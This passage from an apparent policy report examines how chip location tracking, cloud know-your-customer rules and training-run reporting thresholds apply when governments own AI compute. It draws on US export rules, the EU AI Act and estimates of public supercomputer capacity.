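The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when technical safeguards came up, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

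Foster's account is weak evidence on its own, because he wants the bill to pass, he said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine. But other press reports support it. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported, citing unnamed sources, that by December 2025 Nvidia had built an optional software update that uses signal delay to indicate which country a chip is in. Reuters also reported that Google already tracks the locations of its own AI chips.

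Verification works more easily on a company's own chips than on chips whose owners would rather not cooperate, and the industry has a better argument here. Trade associations want proof at global scale before any requirement begins. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that nobody can prove a system at global scale without first deploying it. CSET suggests a reasonable compromise in which companies use the form of verification they prefer for a test period, and BIS then decides whether to require a particular one.

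The association's other objection is that rushing unproven security features into law could undermine global trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a June 2026 news report. Governments that buy chips to depend less on foreigners are the customers most likely to mind. The drafters seem to have anticipated this. The bill does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or any physical change to hardware for location checks. However, suspicious buyers may notice that the bill does not ban such requirements either.

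The Commerce Department can also change chip rules without waiting for Congress. In November 2026 it issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency considers public comments. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Huang, who had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. Issuing a rule this way is faster than passing a law, but a later administration can also withdraw it more easily.

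### Who diverts chips now

The diversion that tracking is meant to stop is already large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI compute. That is about 16 times Humain's order and enough for 33 clusters the size of Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster.

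Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 of these H100-equivalents. The rest of the median is an allowance for undetected smuggling, which is hard to estimate. The documented part alone equals about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself.

The known cases mostly involve private intermediaries. In March 2026, federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Supermicro cofounder Yih-Shyan Liaw, whom they accuse of organizing a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia (Fortune, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. An indictment also alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, which the company denies. In two smaller cases, the Justice Department said it had disrupted attempts to smuggle ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and 50 Nvidia H200 chips.

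State bodies appear more often as recipients. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced routes that include purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and a chip importer worth $4.6 billion. Most large Chinese universities are public, so some of the final users are probably state bodies in a broad sense. But no government outside China is accused in these cases of buying chips for a sovereign program and passing them on.

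The cases show that private resellers are a proven problem, but they are much weaker evidence of how often states pass chips on. American prosecutors can arrest a company's cofounder, but they would have great difficulty charging a foreign ministry. If a government quietly passed chips to a partner, US officials might prefer to settle the matter in private.

State buyers have more reason than shell companies to comply with export rules. A sovereign program wants its chips at home, has paid for buildings and power to run them, and will need another license for the next generation, while a shell company can close after one shipment. On the present evidence, BIS would probably catch more diversion by checking small resellers than large state programs. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained, so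 it matters which buyers it checks.

### Refusal, back doors and chips from elsewhere

The more likely problem with a state is that it will openly refuse to be checked. China has already shown how a government can justify refusing. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back door. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that a year later China objected to the whole package of chip bills, including the Chip Security Act.

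China had its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, so the complaint was probably not only about security. But other governments could share the security concern. Location software requires a chip in a state facility to connect regularly to a server that a foreign government trusts. Even if the software reports only its reply time, the host government must either trust that this is true or inspect the code, and a software update could change what it reports. An intelligence agency would almost certainly reject this arrangement, though a finance ministry might accept it.

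If the chips came with a duty to allow checks, the seller's government would notice when a state stopped complying and would know how many chips were involved. By contrast, privately smuggled chips are often missing for months before anyone notices. Washington might still choose not to act, particularly if the buyer were an ally.

Chips that the United States never sold are a bigger gap. A register based on American exports omits processors that Huawei, Baidu or Cambricon design and Chinese factories make. Estimates of their number vary. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each has about 80% of an H100's peak speed, so meeting that plan would produce the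 equivalent of nearly 500,000 H100s in one year.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025, since the 300,000 smuggled in were a quarter of that amount. Only some of these chips were made in China, so a complete record of American exports would still have covered much of the country's computing power at that point. That share falls as domestic output grows.

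The United States tries to limit this production because it cannot track it. The MATCH Act, the third bill in the defense package, would push US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) said that Congress had softened the bill but it would still stop exports of several critical tools. The history of national processor programs suggests that few other countries could follow China in designing and making their own chips.

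States could buy Chinese chips instead, and American tracking rules may affect how many do. A government that objects to location checks has more reason to consider a Huawei system, which would not come with a US register but might give China access that is just as hard to rule out. Under the Chip Security Act, the Secretary could waive the tracking requirements after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient supply of foreign chips outside the rules. A waiver would therefore end tracking at the point when states had a real alternative to American chips.

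## Customer checks when the cloud provider is a state

A register of AI chips shows who holds them, but holders often rent them out. Know-your-customer rules make the cloud provider responsible for identifying the renter. The rules are designed for cases where the provider, the customer and the government are three separate parties. When a state owns the cloud, it is both provider and government, and if it also trains its own model there, it is the customer too.

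### How a customer check works

The provider starts by identifying the customer. It records the customer's legal name, address and source of payment, then finds out who owns the company, because the owner can matter more than the name on the contract. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reported that the British neocloud Nscale had rented out those chips in Norway to a Singapore company called Spring. Spring is a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, and brought in 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly. Nscale may well have known who owned Spring, but a check of the customer's name alone would have found only a Singapore company.

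Next, the provider adds up how much compute the customer rents, because that total limits the size of any training run the customer can do with it. It flags customers above a set limit and smaller ones that look suspicious, such as a new company with no staff that wants thousands of chips and pays through an unrelated firm. It reports these customers to the government and refuses service if the law or the government requires it.

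Egan and Heim wanted the limit to be "dynamic", so that it would apply to high-risk frontier developers but not to most other customers. A fixed limit would cover more ordinary businesses every year as chips became cheaper, while better algorithms could bring dangerous models below it. Someone has to keep adjusting the limit, which is one reason Egan and Heim said the US government would need staff who could design and run the scheme with industry.

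They also called for other countries to adopt matching rules, since a customer refused by an American cloud can try a foreign one. In 2023 that mostly meant persuading governments to regulate companies, but governments that run their own clouds would also have to be persuaded to accept checks on themselves.

### From the 2024 proposal to the rule now in force

For years, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that its export rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. It reached this conclusion in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could therefore rent one abroad.

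Concern about hacking led to the first attempt at customer checks. In January 2021 the White House issued an order on foreign hackers' use of rented American servers. Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Foreign resellers would have had to run similar checks. Providers would have kept the identity records themselves, and the Department of Commerce said the aim was to make it easier to meet law enforcement requests.

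According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the proposal would also have required a provider to report any transaction with a foreign person that it knew could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for malicious hacking. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability of such training, so a provider could not have avoided this duty by choosing not to look.

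In their response to the proposal, CSET researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but advised BIS to delay the AI monitoring until allies had agreed to complementary rules. Egan and Heim raised the same international problem, which would have been harder to solve for allies that run their own clouds.

The proposal never became a final rule. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert regulation tracker, lists no step after the public consultation closed in April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting duty, but the 2021 order on hacking remained.

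Congress tried to change the law on renting directly. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote use of controlled chips, much as it does for their export. The bill would not set up customer checks, but a cloud company would have to know who its customers are to comply with a license requirement. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It had not become law by June, when two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act to close the same gap. That bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Neither bill is among the three chip bills in the December defense package.

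The interim final rule that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 covers rented chips. It took effect on November 19, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the terms. Exporting advanced chips to a data center now requires a license if the exporter knows that the data center will supply significant compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Exporters and data centers must investigate who owns or controls their customers.

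"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a rating of about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s or 330 Blackwells. This is low for frontier AI, since 750 H100s at the utilization rate assumed earlier would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. ByteDance's chips in Norway total about six times the limit.

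Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two features that make the rule harder to avoid. The rule adds together data centers networked to work as one, and it applies if a data center starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The law firm also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deals contestable, so court challenges are possible.

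This is the closest thing to a know-your-customer duty for AI compute in force in the United States, but it is narrower than what Egan and Heim proposed because it depends on the customer's nationality. This part of the rule lets a data center rent 50,000 chips to a French or Indian developer without telling BIS anything about that customer. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping and social media sites. Since ByteDance and Tencent run such systems, a provider may have to find out how a customer is using the chips as well as who the customer is.

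The rule makes no exception for state-owned data centers. If a ministry installs American chips and rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license just as a neocloud would. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions and tighter chip licensing among the possible consequences. These penalties suit a state operator better than a fine does, but using them against a friendly government would also do the United States much more harm.

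*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia has started to impose a 51% non-Chinese quota on cloud partners that rent out its GPUs abroad. A chip supplier could in principle put the same condition in a contract with a state cloud. But such a quota still allows a lot of Chinese business, and it does not restrict what any customer trains.

### The four roles when a state is the provider

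Heim and colleagues gave cloud providers four roles (securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer) on the assumption that the provider is a company under a government's authority. A ministry, a national laboratory and a state-owned company each still fill some of these roles.

States can be good at securing compute. Their weapons laboratories already have guarded buildings, vetted staff and isolated networks that most commercial clouds would struggle to match. But a private developer that rents compute from a ministry may also want protection from the ministry itself, since a government could have its own uses for an advanced model.

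A state that runs its own cloud would still have usage records. Shared supercomputers use scheduling software that logs which account ran each job, on how many chips and for how long, because the operator has to divide up the time. These logs would usually be enough to reveal a large training run. But a cloud company's report is useful because it gives the government information it doesn't have, whereas a ministry's logs already belong to the government. Sending them to another ministry adds little unless the recipient has some independence, as a national audit office or a parliamentary committee might.

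Foreign authorities would find a state's cloud logs much harder to get than a company's. An American court can order Oracle to produce records, but US law gives foreign governments broad immunity from such orders. The main exception is for commercial activity, so Humain is more exposed to these orders when it rents chips to paying customers than a defense ministry is when it runs its own chips.

In Heim and colleagues' scheme, the verifier confirms who the customer is, works out what kind of job is running, and calculates how much compute it has used. A state provider can do all of this for outside customers. If the state trains its own model, there is no outside customer to identify, and in the other two checks the state only confirms its own account. A national laboratory that trains a model for another agency is an intermediate case. Its staff can see the job, so they could notice a false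 declaration, and they may not answer to the people who ordered it. They would still need somebody to report it to and legal protection for doing so.

Enforcement depends even more on who the customer is. A government can disconnect a private tenant as easily as Amazon can, and it can also prosecute the tenant. If a foreign regulator objects to the government's own military project, the government is very unlikely to disconnect it. Courts or a legislature might force it to in some countries, but secrecy would make that difficult.

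### How public computers choose their users

Operators of many state-funded computers know more about their users than commercial cloud providers do. Renting a few GPUs from a commercial cloud typically requires an email address, a phone number and a payment card. A customer who wants thousands will negotiate a contract, and the provider will check its credit and screen it against sanctions lists. The provider has little commercial reason to ask what the customer's model is for. Operators of public computers usually receive more requests for computing time than they can grant, so they have to ask applicants what they plan to do with it in order to choose among them.

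EuroHPC is a joint body of the European Union and more than 30 countries that buys supercomputers and allocates time on them. Applicants must generally be established in a participating country, and the work must be for civilian purposes. Applicants name a project leader, describe the project and its methods, and estimate the computing time they need. For most larger requests, experts review the scientific merit and technical staff check that the code will run on the machine. Successful applicants write a final report on their work.

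When EuroHPC set up its AI Factories, which offer computing time and support to AI developers, it created quicker routes for companies. Small companies and startups could get 5,000 GPU hours through the simplest route and up to 50,000 through the next. Larger requests went through a fuller evaluation. On H100s at the usual 40% of peak speed, 50,000 hours come to about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. A 10^26 FLOP training run would take about 70 million hours, so a developer could not get enough time for one through a quick application.

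EuroHPC allocates only the EU's share of time on its machines. The countries that helped pay for them allocate the rest under their own rules, so even within Europe no single office reviews every user.

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers and companies time on state-funded machines, mainly Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, both run by universities. UK-based applicants explain their project and how much computing time it needs. Small requests get a lighter review, while larger ones go through competitive calls. Projects have to account for their results afterwards, as with other public research funding. The government also gives time directly to its own priorities, without competition, and promised its AI Security Institute priority access.

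India instead splits the work between the government and private cloud companies. Startups, researchers, students, small businesses and public bodies apply through the IndiaAI compute portal. The government decides who is eligible and pays up to 40% of the cost, and the companies supply the GPUs. Because the government holds the applications and the companies hold the usage records, each could catch the other's errors or false claims. Of the three programs, India's is the most like the scheme that Heim and colleagues had in mind, and adding a reporting duty for the private providers would be fairly easy.

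These procedures assess whether a project is good science and a sensible use of public money, and reviewers may have neither the skill nor the instructions to judge whether the model could be dangerous. Requiring applicants to be established in Europe also does not reveal who owns them. However, staff can compare actual use with a written plan, which commercial providers often lack.

The three programs also have no general duty to tell foreign regulators who used their machines, and final reports go to the funding body. A more serious problem is that application rules cover the users regulators worry about least. A state that wanted to train a frontier model on its own machine would probably reserve most of it by a political decision, bypassing the application process.

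### The same developer with three providers

Suppose a startup in Paris wants 4,000 Blackwell chips for 90 days to train a language model. That is 8.6 million chip hours, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP if each Blackwell counts as 2.3 H100s. The startup could rent from an American cloud with a data center in Europe, from a neocloud such as Nscale, or from a state computer that uses American chips. In one version of this example, the startup's French founders own it, and in the other, a Chinese company has bought it through a holding company in Singapore.

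| Provider | What the provider knows | What US authorities learn if the founders own the startup | What they learn if a Chinese company owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud | Customer, payments, chips and hours; probably that it is a training run | Nothing automatically, but they can demand records | Customer, owner and amount of compute, through a license application |
| Neocloud | The same | Nothing automatically, and demanding records is harder | The same, if the neocloud traces the owner and applies |
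| State computer | The same, plus the project plan and the people involved | Nothing | Nothing, unless the state applies for a license |

The American cloud has no duty under the November rule to tell the US government about the French-owned startup, because the 2024 proposal never took effect. American investigators could still demand the cloud's records, since US law covers American operators abroad. The startup itself may have to report the model to European authorities, but that duty falls on developers, whichever of the three providers they use.

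If the customer is Chinese-owned, the American cloud now needs a license, because 4,000 Blackwells are about 12 times the rule's limit. Such deals can be very large. Oracle is reportedly renting 100,000 AI chips in Southeast Asia to the Chinese company Tencent over five years (Downing, 2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). The rule took effect six weeks after the article appeared, and Oracle could now need a license to continue, unless the chips run recommender systems.

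The neocloud has the same legal duty but perhaps a stronger temptation to neglect it. A provider that earns most of its revenue from one customer, as Nscale did from Spring, could lose its business by investigating that customer's ownership too closely. A hyperscaler has less to lose from refusing a single contract. An outside auditor could reduce this problem for a private company, which is used to being audited.

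The operator of the state computer knows the most about the startup but passes on the least. Its staff have read the project plan and perhaps met the developers. If they discover the Chinese owner, the rule requires the operator to seek a license, but BIS would have trouble finding out if the operator failed to do so. There may be no public contract, stock market filing or American company whose records could reveal the deal. Much depends on whether the government wants to cooperate. A European ministry might well report the case voluntarily, since it would have its own worries about a Chinese company using its computer under a French name.

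### Private data centers have the same gap

A private developer can also avoid customer checks by owning its chips. If the Paris startup bought chips and put them in its own building, no cloud provider would identify it, measure its use or cut it off. US rules already required companies with a Chinese parent to have a license to receive the chips, wherever they operated, but a startup with French owners might face no customer check at all.

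Google already trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centers, and xAI and Meta have built huge clusters for themselves, so customer checks have always missed a good part of frontier training. Sovereign programs would widen that gap. The checks remain useful for finding developers who have to rent compute, including foreign companies that can't buy chips and new companies unknown to regulators.

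Governments can require private companies that own their chips to report their training runs directly. A company that lies risks fines and prosecution, and its employees can go to the authorities. A ministry that lies about its own training run would be deceiving either another part of its own government or a foreign regulator with little power to punish it.

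## Reporting training runs when a state is the developer or host

Most reporting rules apply to the developer of a model, so a company that rents a ministry's computer has the same duties as one that rents from Amazon. The European Union can require a report on any large model that a company sells to Europeans, even if the company trained it in Riyadh. The rules are much weaker when the developer keeps the model for itself, makes it for the armed forces, or is a government, because the law may exempt the model or nobody may have the power to enforce the law.

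### Who must report, and to whom

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model they trained, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 FLOP, and to share the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s, also had to report its size and location. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). In August 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

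The EU's AI Act now comes closest to a true reporting duty for training runs. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a general-purpose model counts as a "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider (the developer that puts the model on the market) two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

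These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness. Providers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendments did not change the 10^25 figure. They mostly concern other matters, such as a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

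California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. All covered developers must report serious incidents to that office, usually within 15 days, but none has to announce a training run in advance. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

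The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than any of these laws. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. They agreed to control their models' behavior during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, and hire an outside auditor. An independent committee of each company's board receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

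A separate voluntary scheme does give the US government some information. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The threshold for which models the scheme covers is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it depends on compute.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must report | To whom | Does the computer's location matter? |
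|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Companies training above 10^26 FLOP; owners of very large clusters | Commerce Department | Only in reports on clusters |
| EU AI Act | In force | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market | European Commission | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, mainly large companies | Office of Emergency Services | No |
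| New York's RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Department of Financial Services | Rarely, since offering the model in New York is enough |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Their own boards | No |

### Models for sale and models for internal use

If the Paris startup from the earlier example trains its model on Humain's chips in Saudi Arabia and then sells it in Europe, it must notify the Commission just as if it had trained the model in Paris. A Saudi company that sells a model in Europe has the same duty. The AI Act covers providers on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

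Public bodies can also be providers. The definition includes any "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model and places it on the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that the law applies to public and private actors inside and outside the EU.

Training on a state's computer makes the report harder to check. A private cloud company could confirm the developer's notice independently, but a ministry that runs the cloud may also be paying for the model. The Commission would then depend mostly on the developer's own figures.

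There is a larger gap when nobody sells the model. For general-purpose models, the Act applies only to providers that place them on the EU market, which means supplying them "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for money or free of charge. A company that gives its model away is therefore still covered, but a ministry that did so might argue that this was not a "commercial activity", a term the Act does not define.

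Many state models might never be used outside the government that made them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the closest private equivalent, a company that uses a model only internally, and finds that whether the Act covers such use is an open question. One argument for coverage is that the Act also applies to anyone who puts an AI system into service, which can mean supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that internal systems therefore fall under the Act unless their developer made and used them only for scientific research.

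That argument helps less with reporting, because the duty to notify the Commission applies to models, and a model is only one part of an AI system. But under one of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory notes that help courts interpret the law, a model should count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for serving others and do not affect people's rights. A tax office that used its own model to choose whom to audit might therefore have to report it, while a public laboratory that used one to plan experiments might not.

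Internal use can last a long time even when a developer plans to sell the model. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. California's law is clearer about internal use because it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage its risks.

### Exemptions for defense and research

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who does the work. A company training a model for a defense ministry could therefore be exempt, just like the ministry itself.

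The word "exclusively" is an important limit on the military exemption. According to the recitals reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, a system with both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act. A police force that later uses a system developed by the army must make sure it complies. General-purpose models suit many kinds of work, so a government might find it hard to keep one for purely military use, especially after spending much of its computing budget on it.

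The boundary is unclear in places. The Act exempts national security but not public security, which includes ordinary policing, and the two are hard to tell apart, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog. The military exemption also mentions only AI systems, whereas the research exemptions mention models too. Leaving out models may make little difference in practice, because a defense ministry would rarely put its model on the market and the Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched.

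The Act excludes systems and models that developers make and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also excludes research, testing and development "prior to their being placed on the market". This is in tension with the duty to notify the Commission as soon as a developer knows that a model will pass the threshold.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the European Commission's guidelines are not binding but show how the Commission will enforce the law. The guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its first large pre-training run, the long initial stage in which it learns from a large amount of general data. A developer that intends to sell a model therefore has to report it early. However, a state laboratory that says it has no such plan may have no obligations until it changes its mind, when the model could already be a year old.

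### Governments that a law cannot bind

State immunity generally prevents one country's courts from trying another state for its official acts, and it also shields a state cloud's records from most foreign court orders. Commercial activity is an exception, so a state-owned company that sells access to a model in Paris could still face European enforcement. A foreign government ministry that trains a model for its own use almost certainly would not.

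Fines would do little to deter a ministry, even if the Commission could collect them. The maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A ministry has no turnover, so its limit would be €15 million, a small fraction of the about $140 million that a 10^26 FLOP run would cost at an assumed price of $2 per H100 hour. The Commission's power to order a model off the European market would be a stronger deterrent, but only for a government that wants to sell there.

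American state laws have a similar limit. The US Constitution prevents California from regulating the federal government directly, so SB 53 would not apply to a model that a national laboratory trained for the Energy Department. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activities. Foreign governments' ministries would probably be exempt from the law's heaviest duties because they have no annual revenue in the ordinary sense. But those duties could apply to Humain if it trained a large enough model and offered it in California.

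Governments could choose to follow the rules they set for companies. The White House Accord's internal checks and outside audits would work in a national laboratory. But a ministry has no board of directors, so some other independent body would have to receive the reports.

### How quickly public computers could pass the thresholds

At the 40% utilization rate assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. For *N* such chips, the time in seconds needed for a training run of *C* FLOP is:

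time = *C* / (*N* × 4 × 10^14)

Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips of this class, which together perform 2.16 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, they would need about 54 days (4.6 million seconds) to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 540 days to reach 10^26.

The table below repeats the calculation for other machines. Japan's ABCI 3.0, which opened to users in January 2025, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed. JUPITER, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of similar speed. The last row shows a site with 100,000 chips, roughly the size the EU wants for its planned AI gigafactories.

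| Computer | H100-class chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 | 54 days | 540 days | 29 years |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 | 47 days | 470 days | 26 years |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 12 days | 120 days | 6.6 years |
| Site with 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 1.6 years |

These times assume that one project has the whole machine and that nothing breaks down. Public computers normally serve many projects at once, and a run on half the chips would take twice as long. Other users of Isambard-AI would surely notice if one project took the whole machine for two months. A skilled team could, however, cut the times by up to half by training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's peak speed.

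The last column is a rough estimate of how much compute the largest training runs used in mid-2026, because leading developers seldom publish that figure. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If training compute kept doubling every six months, as it did for notable models after 2010, the largest runs would have reached 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year later. That is 200 times the EU threshold and 20 times the American thresholds.

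Public machines can therefore handle training runs above the EU threshold long before they can train a frontier model from scratch. Even JUPITER would be obsolete before it finished a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. For now, a report from a state computer would usually be about a model well behind the frontier, unless its developers had found a way to match frontier models with much less compute.

Actual public projects have stayed smaller still. Apertus, a model that Swiss public universities released in September 2025, is a good example because they trained it on a state-funded supercomputer. It has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter needs roughly 6 FLOP per token during training: 2 to produce an output and 4 to work out the adjustment. This gives a total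 of:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Apertus's training compute therefore fell a little short of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It far exceeded 10^23 FLOP, the figure European Commission guidelines use to identify general-purpose models, whose providers have lighter duties such as technical documentation. A training run on Isambard-AI could pass that lower threshold in about 13 hours.

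### Why thresholds reveal less than they used to

Better algorithms have made training compute a poorer guide to what a model can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Prabhakar and colleagues cite a figure of about 2.8 million GPU hours for its training, which comes to 4 × 10^24 FLOP at the rate assumed above. V3 was among the strongest models of its time, yet its training used less than half the compute of the EU threshold. ABCI 3.0 could deliver the same number of GPU hours in 19 days.

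*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) put gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. If we assume, a little more cautiously, that a given capability needs a quarter as much compute each year, a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would need about 1.6 × 10^24 three years later. Isambard-AI could supply that in just over a week. A state laboratory might need more compute than this because leading companies keep many of their best methods secret. But methods still spread between developers through researchers and published papers, and a fixed threshold does not account for this.

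A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model writes answers to a large set of questions, and the new model learns to imitate them. The developer gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without using that compute, so the new model can be more capable than its own training compute suggests. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

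Developers now put much more compute into the stages after pre-training. To make a "reasoning" model, they train an existing model on problems and reward good answers. Ball points out that many thresholds set before this change would have missed the first reasoning models, although these were at the frontier. Legislators can fix part of the problem by counting the later stages. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its 10^26 figure, and the EU counts cumulative training compute.

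No threshold counts the compute that a model uses when it answers. A reasoning model often does better if it works on a question for longer, so an operator can improve its performance after training has ended by using more compute. If a ministry ran 5,400 H100-class chips in this way for a year, at the same 40% rate, it would use about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, seven times the EU threshold, without doing any training.

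Some states may hardly need to train models of their own. Prabhakar and colleagues report that independent assessments in mid-2026 put leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their models. A ministry could take one, adapt it to its own data with a training run far too small to fall under any reporting rule, and run it on a national computer.

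The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one, but generally only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3 that would be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a week on Isambard-AI, and many useful changes need much less.

### Training across several sites

Developers can split a training run between data centers, but the sites must exchange large amounts of data, which slows training. Big companies have done this over fast private links. Independent groups have also trained models on scattered hardware connected over the public internet.

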